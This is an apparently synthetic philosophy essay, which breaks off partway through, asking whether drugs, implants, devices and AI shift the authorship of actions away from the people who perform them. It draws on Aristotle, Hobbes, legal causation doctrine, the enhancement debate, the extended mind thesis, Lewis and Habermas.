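# Does Advanced Technology Shift the Authorship of Action from Persons to Systems and Technicians?

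## What does it mean to be the author of an action?

An agent is the author of an action when the action is the agent's own doing, and not merely something that the agent's body or tools brought about. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about authorship since antiquity, mostly for practical reasons. People need some idea of who acted before they can punish a killing or cheer a goal. Technology complicates the matter because a drug, an implant, an automated vehicle or an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself) can contribute to what a person does, and somebody else has usually fixed in advance how it will behave.

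In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, Sandel (2002) described the extreme case of a baseball player whose implanted computer chips perfect the angle and timing of his swing, so that he hits every pitch in the strike zone for a home run. On one account Sandel set out, this player is not an agent at all, and "his" achievements belong to his inventor. Sandel did not make this his main objection to enhancement.

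The ordinary signs of authorship conflict here. The player walks to the plate on purpose, wants the home run and swings with his own arms. Nobody forces him. Yet the timing and angle, which make the swing a home run, come from a circuit that an engineer designed, perhaps years earlier. It seems too generous to credit the player with them. It also seems odd to credit the engineer, who may be asleep at the time and has no idea who is pitching. Going further requires an account of what authorship is, and most of the vocabulary for that still comes from two old accounts.

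### Aristotle on where an action begins

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines voluntary action by ruling out the two things that make an act involuntary, force and ignorance. An act is forced when its origin lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind or captors carry someone off. An act is done from ignorance, in the relevant sense, when the person doesn't know its particulars: what they are doing, to whom, with what instrument, or to what end. Aristotle's examples include a man who fired a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and someone who gives a patient a drink to save him but kills him with it. Not knowing that murder is wrong is no excuse. A voluntary act is therefore one whose origin (the "moving principle" in W. D. Ross's translation) lies in an agent who knows the particular circumstances.

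Aristotle did not count pressure or temptation as force. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never choose to do so in the abstract, but he moves his own limbs and could refrain, so Aristotle classed the act as mixed and closer to the voluntary. He also argued that if pleasant things compelled us from outside, every action would be compulsory, since everyone acts for the sake of something pleasant or noble. On this account, when a device merely makes one option very attractive or the others worse, the action still originates in the person.

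Help from others does not shift authorship either. Aristotle counted what we achieve through our friends among the things we can bring about ourselves, because the origin is in us. He also allowed for a gap in time between the origin and the effect. Someone who has thrown a stone cannot take it back, but throwing it was in his power. Aristotle used this example to argue that people are responsible for characters they can no longer change, because they formed those characters by their own earlier conduct. The same reasoning applies to any device that a person starts and cannot then stop.

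The wind and the captors are outside the body, but an implanted chip is inside it, so it matters whether "in the agent" means inside the body. *The internal conditions of a just or unjust action*, a chapter from the fifth book of the same work, suggests that it does not. Aristotle defined a voluntary act there as one within the doer's control, and he noted that growing old and dying, which we undergo knowingly, are neither voluntary nor involuntary. A process can therefore run inside a person without being that person's act. If the player cannot influence the chip, its timing of the swing looks more like ageing than like the captain's heave, though the decision to bat with a chip is still as much his as any other decision.

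### Hobbes on owning what another does

Law and politics need a looser connection between a person and an action, because people constantly act on one another's behalf. Hobbes provided one in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), where an *actor* is someone who speaks or acts as another's representative, and the *author* is the person who owns those words and actions. Hobbes compares this to owning property, calling the right to possess goods dominion and the right to do an action authority. An actor acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person who holds that right.

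A steward who signs a contract under his master's commission binds the master as if the master had signed it, but only within the limits of the commission. If the steward only pretended to have a commission, the contract binds the steward, because he is its only author. Anyone who deals with a representative without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk.

None of this requires the author to know the particulars. People who authorise a representative without limit own everything that he says or does in their name, whereas Aristotle would ask what they knew about each act. But Hobbes did require that an author be able to give authority. An overseer may represent a bridge, and a rector a church, but "things inanimate cannot be authors". Nor can children and madmen be authors while they lack the use of reason. Once they have it, they may come to own what a guardian did for them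 if they judge it reasonable.

Hobbes considered inanimate things only as things that human beings represent, and did not consider that a thing might act for a human being, as modern devices do. The obvious way to extend his account is to treat the device as the actor and its user as the author. The user then owns whatever the device does within the authority the user gave it, and the disputes concern what it does beyond that authority.

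### Five tests and four cases

Aristotle and Hobbes both use one word for several relations, and people arguing about technology often switch between them. At least five need separate treatment. An agent may *cause* an outcome, *intend* it, *control* it (be able to steer or stop it), *feel* that they brought it about, and be *answerable* for it, meaning that others can fairly ask the agent for reasons and respond with praise or blame. Four simple cases show how far these relations overlap.

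| Deed | Who causes it? | Who intends it? | Who controls it? | Who feels it as their act? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carpenter drives a nail with a hammer | Carpenter and hammer | Carpenter | Carpenter | Carpenter | Carpenter |
| A client pays an assassin, who shoots the victim | Assassin; the client is disputed | Both | Assassin the shot, client the order | Assassin, perhaps the client | Both |
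| One person shoves a second into a third, who falls | The one who shoves, through the other's body | The one who shoves | The one who shoves | The one who shoves | The one who shoves |
| A thermostat lights the furnace while the household sleeps | Cold air, device, householder, maker | Householder, in a general way | Device, within limits the householder set | Nobody | Householder or maker |

When people call a technology "just a tool", they have in mind something like a hammer, the easy case, in which the action is attributed to the user. Aristotle gives the reason in *Physics*. A man moves his hand, which moves a stick, which moves a stone. Both the man and the stick move the stone, but the man does so more strictly, since he could move it without the stick and the stick could not move it without him. Being the last link before the effect therefore gives the stick no special claim to authorship.

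In the shove, a human body is used as a tool, like the hammer. In Aristotle's version, someone seizes your hand and strikes a third person with it. Your hand is part of the causal chain, and you may know exactly what is happening, but the blow is not your voluntary act because you do not control it. So a person can be awake and part of the causal chain without being the author of the action.

With the assassin, authorship splits between two people who both meet most of the tests. Hobbes's vocabulary only partly fits this case. He held that when an actor does something against the law of nature at the author's command, having earlier covenanted to obey, the author breaks that law and the actor does not. Applied to a contract killing, this would clear the killer, which few people would accept. But Hobbes defines authority as a right to do an act, and a private client has no right to kill that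 he could grant to someone else. The idea that one person can own another's deed works well for contracts but badly for crimes, where the person who commissions the deed becomes guilty and the person who commits it remains guilty.

Causing, controlling, intending and answering for an action are most widely divided in the case of the thermostat. *The Nature of Consciousness* sets out the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structural causes. The triggering cause of the furnace's lighting is the drop in temperature, which explains why it lights now. The structural cause is the thermostat's design, which explains why the device responds to a drop in this way. Control is divided similarly, since the device regulates the temperature minute by minute, the householder chose the setting, and the maker decided what a setting would do. One might even give the device a share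 of the intending, as McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided one does it conservatively. But even if the thermostat "wants" the room at nineteen degrees, it would make no sense to ask it for its reasons or blame it for the cost of the gas.

The tests can also give different results in more serious cases. The legal philosopher Antony Honoré pointed out in *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are responsible for what their employees do, and owners for bites by their dangerous dogs, while many people cause harm without doing anything the law forbids. Feeling is also an unreliable test. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites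 evidence that people often feel in control when they are not, and feel less in control when they see an AI system as an agent, even if their actual control is unchanged.

Causation needs particular care because it is the easiest test to pass. Under the usual legal test, the "but-for" test, a contribution is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This counts far too many things as causes. Honoré gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, so that a child is born who grows up to commit a murder. Without the doctor's negligence the victim would be alive, but nobody would call the doctor a murderer. The test also misses some causes. If two hunters fire at once and either shot would have killed the victim, the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither shot counts as a cause. Hart, Honoré and others therefore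 preferred to ask whether an act was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm. Each hunter's shot passes this test, since it completes a sufficient set without the other, but so does the doctor's negligence. Showing that a chip, a program or an engineer made a difference to the outcome is therefore far from showing that any of them was its author.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

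Designers act before operators, so authorship depends heavily on whether a later act can break the link between an earlier act and the result. Lawyers say that it can, and call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) quotes the standard formula from H. L. A. Hart and Honoré: a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first.

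The House of Lords relied on the formula in 2007 in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. According to the case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who had asked for something to make him sleep. The man injected himself, handed back the empty syringe and soon stopped breathing. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because the man was an informed adult who had chosen to inject himself.

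The doctrine is a rule for attributing outcomes to people, and nothing physical breaks when it applies. Glanville Williams, who defended it in 1989, conceded that it is not a scientific theory and that we can study the causes of human behaviour. Honoré offered a reason for having such a rule. If every but-for contributor had an equal share in an outcome, a student's success in an examination would belong as much to the parent, the teacher, the doctor and the grant-giver as to the student, and people could not regard any achievement as distinctively theirs. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, adds that experimental psychology supports Hart and Honoré's two principles, which hold that people pick out as causes either abnormal events or deliberate choices. This is good evidence about how people judge, but it does not settle whether courts should judge the same way. Critics of the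 doctrine say that what helps explain an outcome need not help assign responsibility for it.

The formula is also hard to apply in practice. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange that the leading example of a free choice is an addict taking his next dose. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He was left in constant pain and later obtained euthanasia lawfully in Belgium. His request was informed and long considered, so under the formula it seems to break the causal link between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal still sent the murder charge to the jury, which had to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury convicted the attacker only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. In *Field*, a man pressed whisky on a victim who knew he was drinking whisky but did not know that his companion meant it to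 kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, accepting that a choice made in ignorance of that purpose is not necessarily informed.

*Field* is relevant to devices. A manufacturer whose customer knowingly puts a product to a bad use is in roughly the same position as Kennedy. The position changes if the customer did not know what the manufacturer had built into the product, or if nobody makes a choice between the design and the deed, as with a thermostat running overnight. In that last case, no free human act breaks the chain of causation, so it runs back to whoever switched the device on or designed it.

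The law can also hold one party responsible without making another less so. Someone who hires an assassin is answerable as an accomplice for procuring the crime, and the assassin remains guilty of it. Courts have held a police officer civilly liable for negligently killing a human shield without excusing the gunman who was hiding behind that person. The claim that authorship "shifts" from persons to technology assumes that persons lose it, and showing that another party is also responsible is not enough to prove that.

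### Three versions of the claim

People who say that technology takes our actions away from us may differ over who becomes the author instead. One version of the claim gives authorship to designers, meaning anyone who fixes in advance how a drug, device or program will behave. Sandel's inventor is the pure example. Control and Dretske's idea of structural causes both support this version, since the designer settled how the chip would respond to every possible pitch. It is weaker on knowledge, because the designer does not know which pitch will come, when, or who will be batting, and Aristotle required an agent to know those particulars. An operator usually also makes a choice after the design is finished and before the action occurs.

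Another version treats the machine itself as the author. Hobbes would have rejected this, since a thing that cannot give authority cannot own an act. Aristotle, however, allowed that animals and small children act voluntarily, although they do not choose in his strict sense, which requires deliberation. If a machine could originate its own movements as an animal does, it might count as the source of a deed without being answerable for it. This possibility underlies the worry about a responsibility gap, where no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

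The remaining version holds that modern deeds come out of a collective system of organisations, procedures and machines in which nobody's contribution amounts to authorship. An early source is the French writer Jacques Ellul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he saw technology in 1954 as becoming the single dominant way of answering every question about human action. If the method always determines the answer, it hardly matters which person applies it. Hobbes thought that a multitude could act as one person, but only through a representative whom each member had authorised, because the unity lies in the representative. A chain of suppliers, programmers, managers and users may have no such representative. In that case, each of them owns a small part of what happened, but no one owns the whole.

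## If a drug or device improves a performance, whose performance is it?

The debate over enhancement contains the fullest discussion of the idea that authorship of an action can shift from the person who performs it to a designer. Philosophers use "enhancement" for drugs, surgery, implants and genetic changes that improve a healthy person's abilities, as opposed to treatments that restore lost ones. Most of the examples come from sport, where it matters who did something as well as whether it was done.

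### Too little agency or too much

Sandel wrote his paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, a panel that advised the US president. He asked what might still bother us about a steroid that was safe and available to every player, so that nobody took a risk or gained an unfair edge. One possible answer is that the drug weakens our capacity to act by our own efforts, and so to deserve praise or blame for what we do. Sandel wrote that hitting 70 home runs with the help of steroids is something less than hitting them through training. As the drug contributes more, he argued, our admiration for the achievement fades, or rather moves from the player to his pharmacist. He took this as a sign that we are responding to the player's diminished agency. His extreme case was a bionic athlete, whose home runs would belong to the inventor.

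The claim about authorship depends on that correction, and Sandel did not argue for it. Admiration for one person can fade without shifting to anyone else. If a chess player wins because her opponent has a fever, we think less of the win without admiring whatever caused the fever. The pharmacist is also an odd person to admire, because pharmacists mostly hand over what other people invented and made. When Sandel got to the bionic athlete, he replaced the pharmacist with an inventor, who at least decided how the device would behave.

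Sandel saw much merit in this account but denied that it identified the main problem. He thought the deeper danger was "a kind of hyper-agency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He called this ambition Promethean and thought it left no room for giftedness, his term for the recognition that our talents are not wholly our own doing. He compared two baseball players, Pete Rose, who excelled through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made excellence look effortless. Sandel thought drugs offended more against DiMaggio's virtue than Rose's, even if they offer a short cut around effort, because striving is not the point of sport and doping carries striving to its extreme. He also imagined altering a gene so that hens no longer wanted to roam and sat contentedly in small cages. If that troubles us, the reason can't be that it erodes human agency, because it increases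 the farmer's control.

An enhanced athlete can do both too little and too much if the two diagnoses concern different acts. A player with a chip may contribute less to his swing but more to deciding what sort of body will swing. But he can be accused of hubris over that decision only if he is its author. Hyper-agency therefore does not support the claim that technology takes authorship away from the people who choose it. If anything, it gives them more to answer for. Sandel himself complained in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that responsibility grows to "daunting proportions" once we attribute less to chance and more to choice.

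In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, the philosopher Frances Kamm (2006) asked whether a desire for mastery really motivates people who enhance themselves, and whether it would make enhancement wrong if it did. As Kurtulmuş (2018) reports in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, she distinguishes wanting mastery as a means, wanting it as one end among others, and wanting nothing else. Someone who wants it as a means still values things outside their own will, namely whatever the mastery is for. Even someone who wants nothing else may act permissibly. Kamm's example is a scientist who seeks a cure for congenital blindness purely to conquer nature. We may not admire his motive, but he should still pursue the cure.

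Sandel replied that she had missed his point, which concerned a habit of mind and not anyone's motive on a given occasion. He added that changing our nature to fit the world, when we could be changing the world to fit us, is "the deepest form of disempowerment". This raises the worry about lost agency again, but it concerns where people direct their efforts, and people still exercise agency when they direct their efforts badly.

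The American judge Richard Posner argued in *In Defense of Prometheus* (2008) that humans would have died out early had they declined to control fire and make tools. He also attacked the contrast between the two ballplayers, arguing that grit is as inborn as good coordination unless one believes in free will in a strong sense. This has a consequence for authorship that Posner didn't draw. We credit Rose with his hits although he did not make himself stubborn, so a hit can belong to a player even when much of what produced it wasn't his choice.

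Posner's test for doping is whether an enhancement disturbs the hierarchy of natural talent that a sport exists to display. Better running shoes help all runners more or less equally, so they pass. A drug that helped slow runners most, until everyone ran at the same speed, would fail, and footraces would disappear. Baseball players may correct poor eyesight, he thought, but should not improve normal eyesight, since sharp vision is one of the talents that batting displays. The test is a poor guide to whose deed something is, though it may be a good way to write the rules of baseball. Some prominent athletes, including the golfer Tiger Woods, have had laser surgery that gave them better than normal vision. A batter with such vision would fail Posner's test, but people would still credit his hits to him and not to the surgeon.

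### Doer and deed

A year after Sandel's paper, the President's Council on Bioethics made a fuller case in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that enhancement weakens authorship. Its chapter on superior performance starts with running. The ancient Greeks ran barefoot. Later runners had shoes, cleats, better food, weights, sprint drills, coaches and high-tech shoes, then injections of erythropoietin (a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells), steroids and stimulants. Muscle-building genes may come next. The Council asked where in this sequence we begin to feel uneasy, and why.

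The Council's answer begins with the unity of doer and deed. A man on roller skates covers the distance faster than a runner, but he isn't running. A cheetah is faster too, but we don't honour it as we honour an Olympic champion. In a race we value a person running, and the time on the clock only records that. The Council allowed that an athlete on steroids still runs, but held that he is "less obviously himself" and has partly become the passive recipient of outside agents that share responsibility for his results.

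The idea of passivity depends on a contrast between improving through what we do and improving through what someone or something does to us. Training improves an ability by using it. People get faster by running and build endurance by enduring, and they can follow the connection between the work and the result as they go. A steroid acts on an athlete's muscles in a way he cannot follow through his own experience, so the improvement seems to him like magic.

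The Council acknowledged that the difference between training and drugs is one of degree, and concluded that some acts are more our own than others. Steroids build much less muscle in someone who stops training. Training also changes the body's chemistry, and a dancer has no more experience of those changes than a steroid user has of his. The right food improves performance too, though all we do is swallow it. In the chapter's words, "We digest and we dance," and both are our doings, though in very different ways.

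It then put an objection to itself. What makes running a human act, on its account, is that the runner runs freely, knowingly and by choice. But an athlete can also choose a drug freely and knowingly. *Human Enhancement*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces a similar reply to Kamm: if someone takes an enhancer after the same reflection that guides ordinary self-improvement, it is unclear why we should call the result passive. (*Human Enhancement* (2015) also reports that many critics now concede authorship and argue only that enhanced successes are worth less.)

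The Council responded with arguments about the mind, the body and aspiration. It granted that taking steroids is in some sense a rational choice, but called it a choice to submit to means that the athlete can neither understand from experience nor control. It also argued that each of us is a particular body with particular gifts as well as a rational will, and that athletes who take muscle drugs are "voting with our syringes to have a different body". Finally, it argued that people want excellence to be their own, and that no sane person would choose to become an ostrich in order to be the fastest runner on two legs.

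The point about the mind is the most relevant to authorship, and it overstates the loss of control. Posner cites a survey of 500 steroid users in which 90 percent took the drugs in cycles of four to twelve weeks, with breaks in between. These people adjust the dose, watch the result and stop. They don't know the biochemistry, but runners don't know why interval training works either. People also commonly choose means that bypass the will. Someone who sets an alarm clock arranges for a noise to wake her at six in the morning whatever she wants at the time, and getting up is still something she does.

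The point about the body proves little about existing drugs. The Council conceded in a footnote that these drugs do not produce a completely different body and that the athlete probably still feels like the same person. Only a change far more drastic than extra muscle, such as becoming an ostrich, would raise the question of who enjoys the victory.

One of the Council's own cases shows why it helps to separate the enhancement from the performance. In East Germany, coaches gave young women on the Olympic swimming team regular doses of a steroid and told them the pills were vitamins. One swimmer, fifteen at the time, later testified that nobody could refuse. By Aristotle's standards, taking the steroid was not her voluntary act, since she acted under threat and did not know what she was swallowing. Officials committed a crime against her, but she did the training and racing, so the swimming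 was still her act rather than theirs.

### Is there only so much credit to go round?

Sandel's talk of admiration shifting suggests that there is a fixed amount of it, so the player must lose whatever the inventor gains. Douglas (2018) tested that assumption in *Enhancement and desert*, focusing on attributability. A deed is attributable to an agent when it is a product or expression of that agent's own agency. This requires more than causing an outcome but less than deserving praise for it, so it is close to authorship as philosophers usually understand it. Douglas noted that people in experiments attribute a success less to someone who used a cognition-enhancing drug, and asked whether they have good reason to.

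When three people rob a shop together, we don't consider each of them only a third as responsible as someone who robs a shop alone, or think a court should punish them only a third as much. The total responsibility for an act can grow with the number of people involved. The designer of an enhancement may therefore deserve some credit for a success without the user deserving any less.

Sport has already had a version of this dispute. In the early years of the modern Olympics, defenders of the amateur ideal objected even to coaching. According to *May the blessed man win*, a critique of the preference for natural talent over doping, they saw the coach as someone else to whom the performance might be attributed. Elite athletes now employ coaches, physiologists and nutritionists, and they still receive the medals themselves.

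Douglas then considered a better argument for the shift, that what matters may be how little the user does, whatever the designer does. On this view, a Formula One driver with the fastest car needs less training and fewer clever decisions to win, so he has outsourced part of the work and the victory expresses less of his own agency. Douglas answered with the example of a scientist who happens to work in a quiet and inspiring place, where discoveries come more easily. She also invests less agency than a rival in worse conditions, yet her discoveries are no less hers. He offered two explanations. A deed may be fully one's own once one's involvement passes some threshold, or executive control may be what matters, meaning that the person decides how to combine her own abilities with other people's help. A driver who helped choose the car's innovations would keep full responsibility for his win.

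Executive control explains a good deal, but it does not settle which deed is still the person's own. A politician who hires a ghostwriter, picks the theme, rejects two drafts and approves the third has executive control over the book. He has published a memoir, but he did not write its sentences and would be lying if he said he had. The quiet room is different because no one in it does the scientist's thinking for her. Whether help removes authorship therefore depends on whether the description of the deed includes the part that someone or something else performed.

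Filippo Santoni de Sio and co-authors built an explanation on this in *Why Less Praise for Enhanced Performance?* (2016). They looked beyond the idea that responsibility shifts to the drug and considered the nature of the activity. Some activities have a purpose outside themselves. If a pill steadies a surgeon's hands, the patient has good reason to be grateful and no reason to withhold praise. In other activities, doing the thing in a certain way is part of what the activity is. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a research review, reports Goodman's related distinction between outcome goods, where the result counts, and process goods, where the activity itself is central. When the process is central, an enhanced performer may earn less praise because he is no longer quite doing what we praise people for.

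This explains why a performance might earn less praise, without attributing the performance to anyone else. For example, a man who finishes a marathon on roller skates has not run a marathon, and neither has the company that made the skates.

### From better shoes to a chip that swings

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) offers a more exact test of how much a performer can lose. On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. Difficulty is a matter of effort and varies from person to person, so crossing a room may be difficult for someone who has had a stroke. To cause a product competently, a person must understand well enough how her actions bring it about. Someone who succeeds by dumb luck does not meet this condition, however hard she worked. The account concerns achievement, which is narrower than authorship, since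 I can be the author of an action, such as opening a door, that is not an achievement.

A batter can get more and more help with hitting a home run. Better shoes give him firmer footing, but he still has to read the pitch and time the swing, so both of Bradford's conditions are met about as well as before.

Training raises a difficulty for the account even without technology. It is meant to make the swing easier, so a batter who has trained for ten years may put less effort into a home run than a novice puts into a foul ball. If only the effort made during the swing counted, practice would stop the home run from being an achievement. The sensible answer is to treat the years of practice as part of the process. That answer works better for Rose than for a prodigy who never had to work much, and some readers will take the prodigy as a reason to doubt that difficulty matters as much as Bradford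 thinks.

Steroids make a batter stronger, so the ball travels further for the same effort. They also speed recovery and let him train more, so his total effort may rise. Drugs that act on motivation complicate this further. *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement* describes two runners, Jacek and Maurice, who both find training a great burden and both finish a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes. Jacek forces himself to train, while Maurice takes a drug that makes each session less of a burden, and so trains longer and more often. Jacek put in more effort per session if effort means struggle against reluctance, but Maurice put in more if it means work done. Maurice still runs the whole race himself, and a batter on steroids still decides when to swing and guides the bat by his understanding of the pitch. The home run is therefore still the batter's achievement, though it may be a smaller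 one.

The next case is a chip that corrects the angle of the swing by a few degrees after the batter has picked his pitch and started to swing. Sometimes his own swing would have cleared the fence, and the chip changes nothing. When he would have missed, he did not competently cause the home run by batting, because his grasp of where the ball was going did not bring the bat to it. He may still know that swinging with the chip on produces home runs, just as a passenger knows that pressing a button brings the lift. In that sense he causes the home run competently, but doing so is hardly difficult. It seems that he acted, and that he intended a home run and got one, but that it was not much of an achievement, and less of one the more often he needs the chip's correction.

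The chips in Sandel's bionic athlete "perfect the angle and timing" of his swing. But he apparently still makes the swing, so it goes too far to conclude that he is no agent at all.

That conclusion fits better if the chip produces the swing by itself, sending signals to the muscles while the batter stands there. His arms move as if someone else had seized them. Walking to the plate with the chip switched on is his action, and he can answer for it, but the swing is not. The engineer did something difficult and understood how it worked, but her achievement was building a device that hits home runs. She did not hit this one, and she never saw the pitch. The Council took much the same view of chess computers, treating them as great achievements of human engineering that only simulate playing chess. The inventor therefore gets credit for the invention, but nobody gets credit for the batting.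 Philosophers call this an achievement gap, in which a good result is produced with a machine and no human can fairly claim credit for the result.

### What if the device is part of the player?

The strongest reply to Sandel and the Council rejects the assumption, made at every step in that series, that the chip and the batter are separate things. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can extend outside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he needs to remember. When Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, she remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off, whereas Otto looks up the address in his notebook first. The notebook plays the same role in explaining Otto's actions as memory does in explaining Inga's, so Clark and Chalmers concluded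 that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They generalised this as a principle of parity, which holds that a process outside the head should count as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

Only some objects qualify. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry earlier, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary.

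Clark and Chalmers also discussed a case much closer to the batter's. Players of the computer game Tetris have to fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen, and a future player might have a neural implant that rotates it as quickly as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to count the implant's rotation as thinking but not the button's. By the same reasoning, a chip that has corrected a batter's swing for years, and that he relies on as he relies on his reflexes, may be one of his reflexes. If so, the chip is part of him, and he doesn't have to share the credit with it. This reply is stronger than the others because it doesn't depend on how much the device contributed.

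Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). People have feared that tools would weaken their minds since Plato complained about writing, and Clark answers that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and whatever else was available. He cited a study that found human Go players' moves became more novel after programs surpassed them. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about training. The players learned from the programs and then chose their moves without help during games, so their case is more like the coached athlete's than the bionic one's.

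Generative AI also fits the 1998 conditions less well than a notebook does. Otto wrote every entry in his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that its user has never seen, let alone accepted. Clark's advice to learn when to trust such systems and when to check them is sound, but it creates a difficulty for the extended mind thesis. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer before relying on it treats the chatbot as she would a knowledgeable acquaintance, who is not part of her mind. If she stops checking, the system comes closer to being part of her mind, but she has less claim to have thought the matter through.

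A more basic limit of the extended mind thesis is that it concerns where a person's mind is, and a process can belong to a person, as ageing does, without being that person's act. A chip might be as much a part of the batter as his liver and still swing the bat without him. The swing is his only if the chip also responds to what he wants and to his decision to stop. If it does, he can use the thesis to give a good answer to anyone who says that the engineer hit the ball.

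Even then the answer depends on who can alter the device. Only Otto writes in his notebook, but companies that sell software usually keep the power to change it. A chip's maker might send out an overnight update that makes the batter swing later at slow pitches, and he would have no idea why his swing had changed. Teaching also changes our brains, as defenders of the thesis can point out, but a pupil can weigh what a teacher tells her, while the batter had no chance to weigh the update. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, a silent update resembles slipping a drug into the batter's drink. It wrongs him because the chip is part of him, and what he does next partly carries out somebody else's decision.

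The power to withdraw a device matters less here. If a vendor switches the chip off when a subscription lapses, the batter gets worse at baseball, as he would after an injury, but his remaining swings are his own. An unused power to alter the chip also doesn't change who hit yesterday's home run. Authorship comes into doubt when the vendor uses that power. A batter who has played for years with a chip that nobody else can touch has a strong claim to the home runs he hits with it, but if the company adjusts the chip between pitches, he is much closer to the man whose arm someone has seized.

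## Can those who design a person become co-authors of that person's life?

The batter was already an adult with his own plans when he was given a chip. An embryo or a small child cannot accept or refuse a designer's changes, which may help settle what the person will later want as well as what he can do. C. S. Lewis and Jürgen Habermas both thought that this puts authorship in real danger. Lewis was writing about planners who shape the values of whole generations, and Habermas about parents who choose their child's genes.

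### Power over those who come later

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis asked who holds the power described by the phrase "man's conquest of nature." Anyone with the money can travel by aeroplane, but the owners and makers can refuse to carry him, and paying them does not make him stronger. Such inventions are also used against people, in bombing and propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over people who do not exist yet, and selective breeding would let the living decide what those people will be like. Lewis concluded that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument.

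Lewis then considered the human race across time. Each generation shapes the next and rejects some of what it inherited. Suppose that one age, perhaps the hundredth century, learns to make its descendants whatever it likes, through eugenics, conditioning before birth and an education based on perfect psychology. Those descendants may own wonderful machines, but they will be weaker than their ancestors, because "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them". Even in the dominant age, only a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would do the choosing.

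Parents and teachers have always tried to mould the young, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would succeed. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but real mothers, nurses and children were too stubborn for such schemes. A more important difference for Lewis was that earlier teachers answered to the same moral law that they taught. He called this law the Tao, borrowing a Chinese word for what he took to be the common core of the world's moral traditions. A Roman father who taught his son that it was noble to die for one's country believed it himself, and the duty bound them both. Lewis compared this kind of teaching to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and conditioning to a poultry-keeper deciding what becomes of his birds. The Conditioners recognise no such law and decide what their subjects' consciences will contain.

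The Conditioners still need some reason to prefer one kind of conscience to another. A sense of duty can't supply it, since they must decide whether people should go on having one. An idea of the good can't supply it either, because they know how to produce a dozen such ideas and are choosing among them. Once they have explained away every motive that is supposed to be valid, only their wants are left, and they will follow the strongest. Those wants come from "heredity, digestion, the weather, and the association of ideas", so nature ends up ruling the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else. Lewis did not suppose that the Conditioners were wicked, but if kind impulses prevailed among them, it would be by luck.

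Lewis thus attributes the deeds of later generations to the Conditioners, then denies that the Conditioners authored them either. The last step is weak, because Aristotle counted acts done from appetite as voluntary. Conditioners who remade the human mind on a whim would therefore have authored that act, and people could fairly blame them for it. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, also denied that the Tao and impulse are the only possible guides. Someone who wonders whether to get rid of his love of chocolate can ask how he came by it, what part it has played in his life and what would follow if he lost it. Jordan thought such self-knowledge would let people change their motives coherently, though he admitted that everything would depend on their state of mind when they decided. He deliberately left aside the case of an elite that changes other people. His reply explains how Conditioners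 might have reasons, but it doesn't show that the people they condition author their own deeds.

### Habermas on the undivided author

Lewis largely took it for granted that people don't own what they do if someone else chose their values. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Habermas (2003) tried to explain why, and his argument doesn't assume an elite or total control. He was writing about "liberal eugenics", in which the state stays neutral and parents choose improvements for their own children. He objected to enhancement to suit the parents' tastes, but accepted genetic treatment that prevents terrible diseases, because a doctor can reasonably presume that the future patient would agree to it.

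Habermas's argument begins with the idea that whenever we act, we assume our intentions are our own and nobody else is speaking through us. To keep assuming this, he thought, a person must be able to distinguish what she is from what has happened to her. Her upbringing can't give her that distinction, because other people's wishes shaped it throughout, but her body can, as long as she experiences it as something that grew and that nobody made. Habermas drew here on Hannah Arendt, who connected our ability to start something new with the fact that every birth is a new beginning.

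Suppose a teenager who had assumed that her genes were unplanned learns that her parents altered them to make her musical. Bad luck in the genetic lottery would only have limited what she could do, whereas a plan expresses someone's intention for her. Its designer takes part in her life as "a co-player" whom she can never face as an opponent. Habermas conceded that she loses nothing if she welcomes the gift and makes the ambition her own. But if she hates the plan, she cannot undo it, and she can no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her life.

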